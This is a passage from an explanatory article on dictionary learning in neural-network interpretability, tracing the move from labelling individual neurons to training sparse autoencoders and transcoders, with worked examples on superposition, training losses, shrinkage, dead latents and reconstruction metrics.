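# Dictionary learning in interpretability: training and validating decompositions instead of labelling neurons

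## Why researchers moved from labelling neurons to training dictionaries

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few parts from a large learned set called a dictionary. In interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, the data are the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers train a second model, most often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild those numbers from a few active units at a time, and then study the units. Many researchers have worked this way since 2023. Before that, they mostly studied and labelled the network's neurons one by one, or trained classifiers for concepts they had picked in advance.

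### Activations, neurons, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, two such lists matter most here. The first is the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The second comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which computes weighted sums of its input and puts each through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry in this second list is a neuron.

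A network can represent a property as a direction, a fixed pattern across many entries, rather than in a single entry. The best-known example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalise from such cases by treating each feature, meaning a property that the network represents, as a direction. The activation is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. They acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define. Of three candidate definitions, they lean towards a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they note that this is slightly circular. Because the definition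 is vague, nobody has a list of a real network's true features against which to check an answer.

Whether individual vector entries are worth interpreting depends on the layer. If someone applies an invertible linear transformation to a set of word vectors and undoes it in the next weights, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every entry now means something else, so no entry was special to begin with. In an MLP layer, by contrast, ReLU acts on each entry separately, which makes features more likely to line up with entries. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for its entries.

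A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label chosen beforehand, such as whether a word is a verb. Probes can therefore only confirm structure that the researcher already suspected, which *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identifies as their main weakness. Neurons seemed to avoid this problem because they are already part of the network, so researchers could study them without first choosing a list of concepts.

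### How neuron labelling worked

The basic method for labelling a neuron has changed little over the years. Researchers run a large collection of inputs through the network, gather those that activate the neuron most, and name what they have in common. Careful researchers also ablate the neuron, which means they set its activation to zero or to its average and observe how the output changes. Without ablation, the label describes only when the neuron fires, and the network might not use that activity.

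In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming of units in image networks. They merged several image collections into one labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, with most labels applied pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the activity level it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with those carrying a given label, such as "lamp", and scored the match as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score passed 0.04. This is a low threshold, although they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

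They also had people check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the units they found interpretable, against 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. In their most important experiment, they randomly rotated the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer. This cut the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies images exactly as before. Individual units in this network therefore matched more concepts than arbitrary directions did, which was good evidence for studying them one at a time.

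The largest effort to label a language model's neurons came in May 2023. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Steven Bills and colleagues, covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on text that made the neuron fire, then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on further text. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. It also said the method described only what makes a neuron fire, not what effect the firing has. A neuron that fires on full stops, for example, might prompt a capital letter or advance a count of sentences.

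Even the highest-scoring labels often failed on new sentences. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of these neurons and built new test sentences for each. The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that matched their labels, and 50% of the strings they fired on matched the labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday".

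This could happen because the scoring procedure used ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activity and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001", half of the description is false. But five random excerpts will rarely include "2001", so the description can still earn a perfect score. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had a causal role. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a supposed year neuron's value with the one it takes on a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

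### Two ways in which labels went wrong

One reason neurons were hard to label is that many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several apparently unrelated things. No short label for such a neuron can be both true and complete. For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model, which Anthropic researchers trained for the study, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

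Judging neurons by their top examples made it harder to notice when they had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning at high activations and show their other meanings only at lower ones, so a reader who sees only the twenty strongest examples will miss the mixture.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows a second way that top examples can mislead. It examines the 768 entries of the vector that the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, produces for a whole sentence. For entry 221, the top sentences from a dataset of Quora questions all asked about the meaning of a song. With sentences from Wikipedia, the same entry picked out historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. With sentences from novels, it picked out people taking things out of bags and pockets.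 A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have confidently given the entry a label that did not fit the other two.

Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual entries, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random draws, so a random direction looked just as meaningful as an entry. The entries also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction within a region are therefore similar to each other, whatever the direction represents.

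This seems to contradict the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues, in which random directions did far worse than single units. But BERT's sentence vector belongs to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect meaningful axes, whereas the AlexNet units sit behind a nonlinearity. The rotation experiment also required a match with a fixed list of concepts, while in the BERT study any pattern that a person could find in ten sentences counted. The safest reading is that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for a label on any unit, including a learned one. The BERT study does not by itself show that MLP neurons are meaningless.

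### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent from four inputs in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

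Adjacent directions in the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's value. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the projection onto its own direction is 1. The projection onto each of its two neighbours is cos 72°, about 0.31, and onto each of the two far corners about −0.81. These false readings are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and subtracting 0.31 first removes the others too, but it also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. Now suppose both neighbours of feature 1 are present, each with value 1, and feature 1 is absent. The projection onto feature 1 is 0.62, while the projection onto each neighbour is only 0.19. After the subtraction and ReLU, the only feature with a nonzero reading is feature 1, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse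 enough that such collisions are rare.

A space with many dimensions can hold far more features with little interference than a two-dimensional one, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Mathematicians had already studied how to recover such features in their work on compressed sensing, the reconstruction of a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries.

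The demonstration used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition, because a rotation alone can produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features at right angles in two dimensions are both turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. The survey therefore defines superposition by the feature directions and by whether a decoder can read the features back, rather than by neurons.

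### Why training networks without superposition did not help

The Anthropic researchers spent a long time trying to train networks without superposition, the suspected cause of the trouble. They pushed networks towards fewer and fewer active neurons, until only one could fire at a time. This rules out superposition because no two directions are ever in use together, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

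Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a network of one neuron. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The neuron can only fire or not fire, so the network can make only two predictions. The network's loss is cross-entropy, which language models are trained to minimise. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token.

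Suppose first that the neuron fires only for A. On a quarter of the inputs the network predicts the right token with certainty and the loss is zero. On the other three quarters it must spread its prediction evenly over B, C and D, and the loss is ln 3. The average is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. Now suppose that the neuron fires for both A and B. When it fires, the network gives each of those two tokens a probability of one half. When it does not, C and D get one half each. The loss is ln 2 on every input, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron wins. (A neuron that never fires would leave a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.)

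The reason is that a neuron with one meaning narrows the prediction a lot on a quarter of the inputs and only a little on the rest, whereas an even split narrows it on every input. The loss is the same whichever two features share the neuron, so training does not favour grouping related ones. The example is tiny, but in a network where only one neuron fires at a time, the same calculation applies to the inputs on which that neuron fires. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture will produce a language model whose neurons all have single meanings, as long as it is trained with cross-entropy. Their argument has some experimental support but is not a proof.

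Milder interventions had similar problems. An earlier Anthropic team designed an activation function called SoLU to align features with neurons, but it appeared to make some neurons easier to interpret and others harder. A study of a toy compressed-sensing task found polysemantic and single-meaning solutions with equal loss. This suggested that training could steer towards single-meaning solutions, but the equal loss turned out to be specific to that task.

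The remaining option was to decompose the activations of the trained network without changing it. The argument that the loss favours polysemantic solutions is weaker here, because a sparse autoencoder minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, and a polysemantic solution does not necessarily do better by that measure.

### Where dictionary learning came from

Neuroscientists used dictionary learning before it was applied to language models. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) linked the responses of cells in the visual cortex to a code that describes natural images with few active elements. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) studied overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*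 (2016), by Arora and colleagues, applied sparse coding to word vectors. A decomposition of this kind represents "apple" as a weighted sum of parts such as fruit, dessert and mobile technology. In 2021, Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, learned one dictionary for all twelve layers of the transformer BERT. One of its elements separated "left" the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained for that purpose. After *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed dictionary learning as a way to undo superposition, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on a small transformer. In the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, applied the method mainly to the residual stream of small language models. That same autumn, Bricken and colleagues applied it to the MLP layer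 of a one-layer transformer and judged the learned units much easier to interpret than the neurons.

### What changes when the unit is learned

In all this work the decomposition has the same form:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, and each d is a direction in the dictionary. Each f(x) is how active that direction is on the current token, and nearly all of them are zero. A direction together with its activity is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, which assumes that it matches a property the network represents, the very claim in question.

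A neuron is part of the network, which computes with it even if researchers label it wrongly. A latent is learned in a separate training run, and it depends on the dictionary size, activity penalty and text chosen for that run, as well as on a random starting point. Latents can be mislabelled too, but unlike neurons, they may also be artefacts of the training run that correspond to nothing the network uses.

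There is evidence for the second risk. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, and about 65% of the latents were never active on a sample of ten million tokens. Those latents exist because the researchers chose a dictionary of that size. Others may reflect only regularities in the text. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that possibility, and they leave open whether networks are in any deep sense made of features. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Whether neurons are interpretable is also still disputed, and some researchers argued in 2026 that they are.

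One useful check is still independent of the training, which is to change a latent and see whether the network's output changes as the latent's description predicts. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what later parts of the network do with them, so this agreement cannot be something it was trained to produce.

Using a dictionary takes more work than labelling neurons. Researchers have to decide which activations to decompose, train the dictionary, and record their choices. They then have to measure how much of the activation, and of the network's performance, the reconstruction preserves, and how many latents it uses. They need to test individual latents at all levels of activity and on more than one dataset, and then by intervention. They also have to compute the same scores for random controls and repeated runs, and where possible on artificial data whose true features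 are known. Probes and plain neurons should get the same tests, since either may be sufficient and take less work. Researchers need all these results to judge how strong a claim they can make about the network.

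## Choosing what to decompose and training the dictionary

### The site and the text

A dictionary decomposes the activations from one place in the network, called the site. An MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix of output weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore decompose the neurons' activations, the layer's output or the residual stream, and the choice limits what they can conclude from the latents.

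Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neuron activations after the ReLU. A dictionary trained at this site splits up what the neurons of one layer jointly represent, so its latents can be compared directly with those neurons. A dictionary for the MLP output covers only what the layer adds to the residual stream. If a latent there matches a property, the layer contributed to representing that property. The residual stream holds the contributions of all earlier layers, so a latent there is evidence that the information is available at that depth, but it doesn't identify which layer computed it. Finding a latent at any of these sites is not enough to establish that later layers use the information.

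Templeton and colleagues decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer entries than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Because it adds up the contributions of different layers, it should also help with features that several layers produce jointly. Templeton and colleagues also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI decomposed the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet a specialisation in predicting the next token.

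The text matters as much as the site, because a latent can form only for a property that occurs in the training text. The network may represent a rare topic even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile, a large public collection on which they had also trained the transformer. They drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them so that each training batch mixed many contexts. They believe many of their latents would appear with other data, but some are very likely specific to this dataset.

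Passage length is another restriction. Gao and colleagues fed GPT-4 only 64 tokens at a time, which they acknowledge may be too short for its most interesting behaviour to appear. A dictionary trained on such short passages is poor evidence of how the model handles long documents. However, latents sometimes apply beyond their training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary on text alone, yet its latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge.

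A transcoder has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. For an MLP layer, the encoder reads the layer's input and activates a few latents, and the decoder adds up their directions to approximate the layer's output. Each latent thus links a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output, which helps researchers trace a computation from layer to layer. However, a transcoder only imitates the layer and may compute the same output in a different way. One common extension, the skip-transcoder, adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents have to account only for the rest. Another, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a latent that reads at one layer contribute to the outputs of later layers as well. Researchers often do not need to train their own transcoders. For example,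 *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses released transcoders for several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and for Llama 3.1 8B, and cross-layer ones for two smaller models.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A standard SAE computes its latents and its reconstruction in two steps:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f(x) is the list of m latent activities, where m is usually much larger than n. Each row of the encoder matrix W_e holds the weights that one latent applies to the activation, and b_e holds one constant per latent that raises or lowers its threshold for firing. The columns of the decoder matrix W_d, one per latent, are the dictionary's directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. The encoder first subtracts the constant b_d from x, and the decoder adds the active directions to b_d to produce the reconstruction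 x̂.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which uses the L1 norm, ‖f(x)‖₁. Since no latent activity is negative, this norm is the sum of the activities. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Its effect depends on the scale of the activations, so a value of λ means little without knowing how they were normalised.

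A small example shows why the penalty is necessary. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If three dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ sum to zero, adding the same amount of all three doesn't change the reconstruction. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) rebuild an activation equal to d₁, but so do (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and any other (1+t, t, t) with t ≥ 0. The squared error is zero in every case, so minimizing it alone doesn't favor any of these solutions. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients does, because that sum is 1 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, where only one latent is active instead of three.

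This answer is right only if the network's features are sparse. If the network had represented all three features, with strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the activation would have been the same, and the SAE would still have used only the first feature. A low loss therefore does not confirm the assumption that the features are sparse.

An SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser. Halving every latent's activity and doubling the length of every direction would cut the penalty in half and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activity by the length of its direction when computing the penalty.

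Researchers also have to decide whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Cunningham and colleagues made each latent read and write along the same direction, partly because this halves the memory needed and leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. Sharing weights did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes did on MLP data. Bricken and colleagues kept the weights separate. They found that when several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions are further apart, which helps keep one latent from firing on another's input. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean they were identical). When the weights are separate, the decoder direction is the better estimate of how the network represents a feature, and the encoder direction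 shows how the SAE detects it.

### Shrinkage and how newer SAEs deal with it

The same penalty makes latents report values that are too low, an error called shrinkage. Suppose that an activation lies along a single latent's direction, at a distance x = 2 from the starting point. The accurate activity is f = 2. With λ = 0.4, however, training minimises

(x − f)² + 0.4|f|

At x = 2 the slope of this expression is −2(2 − f) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. The loss there is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the accurate value, f = 2. The latent's activity is reduced by 0.2 at any x above 0.2, so weak activity shrinks by a larger fraction. For example, an activity of 0.5 becomes 0.3.

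Scaling the values back up after training does not repair the directions the SAE learned, which the penalty has also influenced, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Ideally, training would penalise L0, the number of active latents, rather than the sum of their activations. But L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training to follow.

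Their Gated SAE splits the encoder into two parts: a gate that determines which latents are active, and a second part that estimates how strong they are. The penalty applies only to the gate. In the example, the gate's value would still shrink to 1.8, but the latent would be active because this is above zero, and the second part could return 2. Because an on/off decision has no useful slope, training penalises the gate's value before the decision. It also requires the decoder to rebuild the activation from these values, so that the gate learns to detect something useful. The two parts share most of their weights. A training step takes 50% more computation than for a standard SAE of the same width, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% larger dictionaries. Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction, and the systematic underestimate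 disappeared. Their latents were not clearly easier to understand, scoring 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2 in a largely blind comparison, with a margin of error that reached down to zero.

TopK SAEs don't use the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. In the example, training therefore no longer pushes an active latent's value away from 2. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for better values. For standard SAEs, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage, but for TopK SAEs they were not. Researchers can also set L0 directly as k, instead of finding it by trial and error through λ.

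The fixed number is also the main weakness of TopK, since a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, applies the limit to a whole batch instead of to each token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with latent values 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps two values for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the six, three from the first token and one from the second. On real activations, the number per token ranged from one to more than 80.

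During BatchTopK training, a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the selection rule with a single fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest activations kept in a number of batches. At equal average sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model.

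A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold θ for each latent. Values below θ become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is on the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 per active latent. At x = 2, outputting 2 gives a loss of 0.4, while outputting 0 gives a squared error of 4. Outputting 1.8 would not reduce the penalty. At x = 0.5, outputting 0 gives the lower loss, because the squared error is only 0.25. Such an SAE therefore drops weak activity altogether, whereas a standard one would underestimate it.

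Bussmann and colleagues note that researchers cannot set the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE directly and may need several training runs to reach a target. In their comparison, BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less at two of the three sparsity levels.

In a large dictionary, many narrow latents can replace a general one, or a general latent can fail to fire wherever a narrower one fires, an error called absorption. Matryoshka SAEs address this by arranging the latents in nested groups, for example the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and training on the sum of the reconstruction errors that each group makes on its own. Because the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activation without the others, the loss favours general properties in those latents,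 and the later ones add detail. This loss works with any of the activation functions. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's 2025 suite, are JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

### Width and sparsity

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 latents (one per neuron) and 131,072, and focused on one with 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Gao and colleagues reached 16 million on GPT-4.

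Wider dictionaries rebuild activations more accurately, but the returns diminish. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results that predicts the error from the width and k, the number of active latents per token. The error is expressed as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. At k = 32, the formula gives about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and about 0.20 would remain at any width. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

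A dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error without being better. With unlimited width and only one active latent per input (k = 1), an SAE could assign a latent to every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how activations are composed. When Gao and colleagues set k to 512 for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of all tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret. A poorly chosen L0 can also make individual latents mix several features.

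No formula gives the right combination of width and L0, so researchers train several dictionaries or follow the advice of those who have. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the page for one Gemma 3 model's dictionaries, lists widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million, and target L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. It generally recommends the two middle widths and the middle L0 range, but warns that the best choice depends on the task.

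### Dead latents

Many latents in a wide dictionary stop firing during training. A latent that outputs zero on every token contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss gives no information about how to improve it, and it usually stays dead. Templeton and colleagues found that 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in their largest. Much of the computation for the largest run therefore went into unusable latents.

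Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they found the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one for each dead latent, with probability proportional to its squared loss, so they mostly drew activations the SAE handled badly. The drawn activation, scaled to length 1, became the latent's new decoder direction. They gave the encoder the same direction at a fifth of the usual strength, so that the revived latent would fire only weakly at first and disturb the others little. This worked better than restarting the latents at random, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss.

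Gao and colleagues kept most latents from dying by starting training with each latent's encoder and decoder pointing in the same direction, and by adding a small loss term. This term gives dead latents a training signal by using those closest to activating, typically 512 of them, to predict the error left by the main reconstruction. It adds about 10% to the computation. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures, compared with 7% of the 16 million latents on GPT-4 with them.

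A dictionary with few dead latents can still be poor. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that fired on only about one token in 10 million. Almost none were interpretable, and the group appeared to be an artefact of training. Researchers should therefore check how often each latent fires, as well as how many never do.

### Data, computation and published dictionaries

The amount of training data varies widely between published runs. Cunningham and colleagues trained the dictionaries for one of their experiments on about 7 million activations. Bussmann and colleagues used 1 billion tokens, Bricken and colleagues 8 billion, and Gao and colleagues 40 billion for their largest run. Bricken and colleagues report that more data made the latents subjectively sharper, and that it was important not to train the SAE on the same activation twice. If a property occurs once in a million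 tokens, a run of 1 billion would provide only about 1,000 examples for training its latent.

Wider dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the latents therefore requires about 1.6 times as many tokens. Training compute grows with the product of latents and tokens, so it roughly triples. OpenAI lacked the compute to train its largest dictionary to that point. Larger language models also need wider dictionaries for the same accuracy.

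Templeton and colleagues used such trends to plan their largest run, an SAE with 34 million latents. They trained many smaller SAEs, recorded the lowest loss for each amount of computation, and extrapolated to choose how long to train the largest one. At the budgets they tested, the optimal width grew somewhat faster than the optimal training time. This procedure finds the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. It is uncertain whether the resulting latents are also the most useful, and Templeton and colleagues call the loss an imperfect proxy.

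Training a dictionary can require nearly as many resources as training the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide. The encoder and decoder would each have 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, or 20 billion in total for a single layer. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the high cost of training a full set of SAEs is the main obstacle to research outside industry, so they published a set for Gemma 2.

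Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers far more, with JumpReLU SAEs and skip-transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and some dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) says that producing the suite required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) added SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

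Anyone who uses a published suite inherits its choices of site, text, width and sparsity. For example, *Beyond a Bag of Features* notes that Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries in the recommended middle L0 range for only some layers. A study that compares all layers has to use one of the other two ranges.

### Should the encoder be weak?

An SAE's encoder only roughly approximates the best sparse combination of given directions for an activation. Finding the best combination is a hard search problem, and classic dictionary learning methods work on it step by step for each activation. An SAE instead learns one formula and applies it to every activation in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods and had problems with overfitting. They chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations.

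Their other reason is that a powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations. The exact version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and a network certainly does not solve it between two layers. A feature that only such a search can recover plays no part in the network's computation, so the dictionary should not list it as something the network represents. But an SAE's encoder consists of weighted sums and a ReLU, like an MLP layer, so an MLP layer could plausibly extract the same features as the encoder.

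The opposing argument is that a weak encoder misses features that are present. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) defines the amortisation gap as the difference between an SAE's coefficients and the best possible ones. It proves that an encoder with one linear layer followed by a nonlinearity always has such a gap when there are more features than dimensions, at least two features can occur together, and few enough occur at a time that a better method could recover them all.

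The three directions in the plane show why. Suppose at most two of the three features are ever present, so each activation has exactly one correct set of coefficients. Latent 1 should equal 1 when feature 1 occurs at strength 1, whether alone or with feature 2 or feature 3 also at strength 1. These three activations are (1, 0), (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2). The encoder can only compute a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant. Because the three points do not lie on one line, the only such sum that equals 1 at all of them is the constant 1. But then latent 1 would also wrongly equal 1 when feature 2 occurs alone. TopK and JumpReLU do not solve this, since an active latent still outputs the same weighted sum. An encoder with one more layer can get all these cases right.

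O'Neill and colleagues then measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the coefficients, the coefficients from step-by-step sparse coding had a correlation with the true ones over 10% higher than those from an SAE. They also trained three dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents, using a standard encoder, an encoder with an extra layer, and a step-by-step search. A language model wrote and tested descriptions for 500 latents from each dictionary, much as GPT-4 had done for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The median score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

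O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable latents do not require a simple encoder. Their result supports this, at least for one layer of a small model, but it does not address Bricken and colleagues' worry. A stronger encoder could compute a property that the network never computes, and the resulting latent could still be easy to describe. The step-by-step search, the kind of method Bricken and colleagues had in mind, did no better than the standard SAE in this test, though O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not tuned it well. They also did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

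The original argument for a one-layer encoder is stronger at some sites than at others. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, no further MLP layer follows the activations they decomposed, so the network cannot recover a feature that takes several steps to extract. In the middle of a large model, dozens of later layers could together extract features that a single layer cannot, so the limits of a one-layer encoder look more arbitrary. O'Neill and colleagues argue similarly that the activations of a deep transformer are themselves the product of many rounds of computation.

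The two positions also agree more than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as an approximation to stronger methods, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) still treats SAEs the same way. Researchers can keep a trained dictionary, replace only its encoder with a search, and intervene on the latents that only the search finds. If the network's output changes as the latents' descriptions predict, the encoder missed something that the network uses.

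## Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers test a trained dictionary on held-out text. They measure how closely its reconstruction x̂ matches the activation x, how many latents it uses, and how well the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x.

### Explained variance

The raw squared error is hard to interpret because activations in some layers are far larger than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error they would make by always guessing the average activation, x̄:

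explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over all tokens in the test text. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0. Many papers instead report the fraction on the right, called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or normalised mean squared error. The GPT-4 formula gives an error of 0.30 for 16 million latents at k = 32, which is equivalent to an explained variance of 0.70.

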